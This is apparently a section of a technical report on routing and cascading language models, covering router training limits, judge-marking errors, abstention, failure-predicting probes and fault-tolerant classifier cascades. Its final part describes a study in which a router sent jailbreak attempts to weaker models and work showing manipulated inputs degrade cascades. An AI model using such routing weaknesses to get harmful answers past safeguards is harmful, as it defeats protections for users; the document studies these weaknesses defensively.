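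Lu and colleagues trained eight routers on over 300,000 questions, more than ten times as many as before, using larger text encoders and training the encoders along with the routers. Together, these changes raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points. They conclude that routers learn which models are good in general but not which questions a particular model will get wrong. They suggest giving routers part of each model's attempt as well as the question, which would make routers more like cascades.

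If this is right, a router could identify the strong model as better at code but could not predict which payment change the weak one will get wrong. The company can already act on the strong model's advantage at code by using fixed assignment, which costs almost nothing to run.

### Faulty marking and lopsided data

Routers also pick up any mistakes in their training data. Garg and Sagtani ran four of Google's Gemma 4 models on 51,689 questions and had a language model mark the answers. For two multiple-choice tests, they compared its marks with the official answers. On medical exam questions, the marking model gave the two largest models full marks nearly six percentage points more often than they chose the right answer. It often accepted well-organised medical explanations that ended in the wrong choice. A router trained on such marks could learn to overrate a model on the questions where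 its mistakes are most dangerous.

On a test of general knowledge, the judge scored the models 11 to 24 points too low. About 65% of the answers were cut off by a length limit, which explains part of the difference. The largest model beat the smallest by 29 points when graded against the official answers but by only 16 when graded by the judge, so a router trained on the judge's scores would use the smallest model too often.

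Imbalanced data caused another problem. Garg and Sagtani trained three routers on 12,000 general instructions. They labelled each instruction with the smallest model whose answer the judge had accepted. For 79.3% of the instructions, this was the smallest of the four models. Standard training produced routers that always chose that model, which matched 79.3% of the labels without distinguishing between instructions. Garg and Sagtani estimate that such routers lose 13 to 17 points on knowledge tests.

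A router trained to recognise critical tasks could fail in the same way. If 1% of the training tasks were critical, it could be 99% accurate without flagging any of them. Garg and Sagtani recommend training methods that penalise mistakes more heavily when their consequences are worse.

### Routing each agent's call

Feng and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for routing within agent teams. They arranged agents in five kinds of team and let a router choose one of 18 open-weight models for each agent's call. Six of the seven trained routers did better than always using the largest model. The best averaged 76.48, against 71.48 for the largest model.

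Li and colleagues compared routers with the most accurate single model, while Feng and colleagues compared them with the largest, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The largest model averaged 38.72 on single requests across several kinds of task, barely more than the smallest model's 37.94. Feng and colleagues' study is good evidence against choosing models by size, but it does not show that a router would beat a model the company had chosen by testing.

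GraphRouter was the exception among the seven. It had the best average on single requests but averaged only 69.24 in the agent teams. A company that wants to route its agents' calls should therefore test the router on those calls.

### Declining to answer

A system can also avoid mistakes by declining tasks. Zellinger and colleagues gave each model in a cascade two confidence cut-offs. If the model's confidence is above the higher cut-off, the cascade returns its answer. If it is between the two, the next model tries. If it is below the lower one, the cascade abstains, and a person can take over.

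Early abstention is when a model before the last one in a cascade abstains. The method relies on the fact that small and large models tend to have trouble with the same questions. If the small model's confidence is very low, the large one would often abstain too, so the cascade can avoid the cost of running it.

Zellinger and colleagues tested 16 pairs of models on six benchmarks. They combined errors, running costs and abstentions into a single penalty, with various weights. Letting the first model abstain, rather than only the last, lowered the penalty by an average of 2.2%. Results for individual benchmarks ranged from 2% worse to 7.3% better. On average, the abstention rate rose by 4.1%, while costs fell by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%.

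The method works best when running the large model is expensive and abstaining costs little. For the company, though, abstaining early saves a 50-cent call to the strong model but sends the task to an engineer who charges $100. This is worthwhile only if the strong model has less than a 0.5% chance of doing the task well enough to make the engineer unnecessary, so the company should normally let the strong model try first. If a mistake costs $1,000, the company should then call the engineer when the strong model's answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

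Abstention has the same weakness as escalation, since neither happens when the model is confident and wrong.

### Predicting failure before the answer

A model's internal activity contains information, absent from the question's text, about how likely the model is to answer correctly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to predict from this activity whether a model will succeed. The probes read the activity after the model has processed the question but before it writes anything. On the MATH competition problems, a router using the probes matched the accuracy of the best model in its pool at up to 70% lower cost.

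The probes predicted success less well when the model did more reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing would give 0.5. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the reasoning setting went from low to high, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more complex probe recovered most of the loss, reaching 0.76 at the high setting.

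The study also shows why difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for a model. Probes predicted how hard students had found a problem much more accurately than they predicted how often the model would solve it, and the two kinds of difficulty diverged further as the model reasoned more. An engineer who gives the weak model the tasks that look easy may therefore misjudge which ones it can do.

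The company could use probes only on models it runs itself, because customers who reach a model over the internet normally cannot access its internal activity.

### "I don't know" cascades

Some of the researchers who developed mixed-criticality scheduling also study cascades of classifiers for machines such as drones and self-driving cars. These cascades are meant to save time instead of money. *Scheduling IDK classifiers with arbitrary dependences* (Abdelzaher, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes cascades in which each classifier either names what it has detected or returns "I don't know" (IDK), in which case the next one runs. The last classifier, which can be a large neural network or a person, always gives an answer.

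Engineers set a classifier's confidence cut-off by running the classifier on examples with known answers. They choose the lowest cut-off at which a required share of its definite answers, say 95%, are right. A stricter requirement makes the classifier return "I don't know" more often.

The engineers then have to decide which classifiers to include and in what order. Suppose two classifiers take times C₁ and C₂ and give a definite answer with probabilities P₁ and P₂. If the first one runs first, they take on average

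C₁ + (1 − P₁) × C₂

Comparing this with the reverse order shows that the classifier with the lower ratio of C to P should go first if the two are independent. A fast classifier that often fails to return an answer can therefore be a better first choice than a slower one that rarely fails.

Real classifiers tend to give up on the same inputs. Abdelzaher and colleagues ran four versions of an image classifier on 50,000 pictures, and each version returned "I don't know" on between 41% and 57% of them. If the versions had given up independently of one another, all four would have done so on about 5% of the pictures, but they did so on 32%. If those pictures then go to a final classifier that takes one second, that step adds an average of 318 milliseconds per picture, compared with 54 if the versions had been independent.

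Their solution is to measure how often each combination of classifiers gives a definite answer. Whether a classifier has to run depends on which others have already run, but not on the order in which they ran, so a computer can find the best cascade without trying every sequence. For ten classifiers, it has to consider 1,024 sets instead of more than 3.6 million orderings.

With a 95% requirement, up to one in 20 definite answers may be wrong, and the cascade stops at the first definite answer it gets. In *Optimal Synthesis of Fault-Tolerant IDK Cascades for Real-Time Classification*, Baruah, Bate and colleagues (2024) treat a wrong definite answer as a fault. Their cascade needs matching answers from two classifiers to tolerate one fault, and from three to tolerate two. If the answers differ, or too few classifiers give a definite answer, the last classifier decides.

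The classifiers that agree must also be unlikely to fail together. Baruah and colleagues do not let two classifiers confirm each other if they share a sensor or if the correlation between their failures is above about 0.1. Few pairs of language models would pass this test, since the average error correlations in *Using several weaker models for one critical task* were 0.25 and 0.39.

Order still matters in the fault-tolerant version. In one of their examples, four classifiers take 10, 12, 20 and 280 time units, and a final one takes 500. Running the 20-unit classifier before the 280-unit one takes 455 units on average, compared with 495 the other way round.

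Baruah and colleagues also tried the method on nine classifiers that detect a vehicle from sound, ground vibration or video. They set the last classifier's running time at 40 seconds.

| Faults tolerated | Average time when no fault occurs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 s |
| One | 23.9 s |
| Two | 39.4 s |

Protecting against a single confident mistake made the cascade about 50 times slower, and protecting against two removed nearly all of its benefit. The slowdown was this large because few of the classifiers could confirm each other, so the slow last one had to run much more often. If the last classifier takes only one second, a cascade that tolerates one fault takes 0.84 seconds, just 16% less.

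These figures depend on a last classifier that can have any running time and that Baruah and colleagues assume never fails. The company's strong model sometimes fails, so payments would still need the checker described earlier.

A fixed order can also waste time. In *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Classification with IDK Classifiers*, Baruah and Burns choose the next classifier according to which ones have already answered. In their example, the first two of four classifiers always succeed or fail together, and so do the other two. If the first returns "I don't know", its partner will too, so skipping the partner reduces the average time from 74 units to 50. They invented the example to show the benefit, but the principle would suit the company's cascade. If one cheap model cannot do a task, the next one to try should be as different from it as possible.

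### Sorting by risk

A router can ignore risk even when a request is plainly dangerous. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin introduced the DSC ("diverse, simple, and categorized") benchmark, which groups requests by type, including coding, mathematics, translation and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. They tested three routers trained on preference data and two commercial ones. One of the trained routers sent every coding and mathematics request to the strongest model, even when a simpler one would have been good enough. It sent jailbreak attempts to weaker models, which made a harmful answer more likely.

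That router seems to have sorted by topic, and a jailbreak may look like ordinary conversation. Sending a jailbreak to a weak model can be sensible, as with the Fable 5 safeguards described earlier, but the developer should make that choice deliberately, not leave it to a router trained on something else. Attackers can also target the sorting itself. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) showed that manipulated inputs can make cascades both less accurate and more expensive.

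OpenAI has tried sorting by consequence on a large scale. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A message from someone in distress may be short and easy to answer fluently, so a router that sorts by difficulty could well send it to the cheapest model.

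Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o complained that ChatGPT was switching models without telling them. OpenAI replied that the switches applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. Some unwanted switches are hard to avoid because the messages that should trigger a switch are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would raise about 20 false alarms for every message that did contain such signs.

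Also in October, OpenAI began sending these conversations to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that it said now handled distress as well as the reasoning model did. The conversations were as critical as before, but OpenAI had evidence that a faster model could handle them. The company with the payment work could likewise keep its tasks marked as critical and move them to a cheaper model only if tests on payment work showed that model to be just as dependable.
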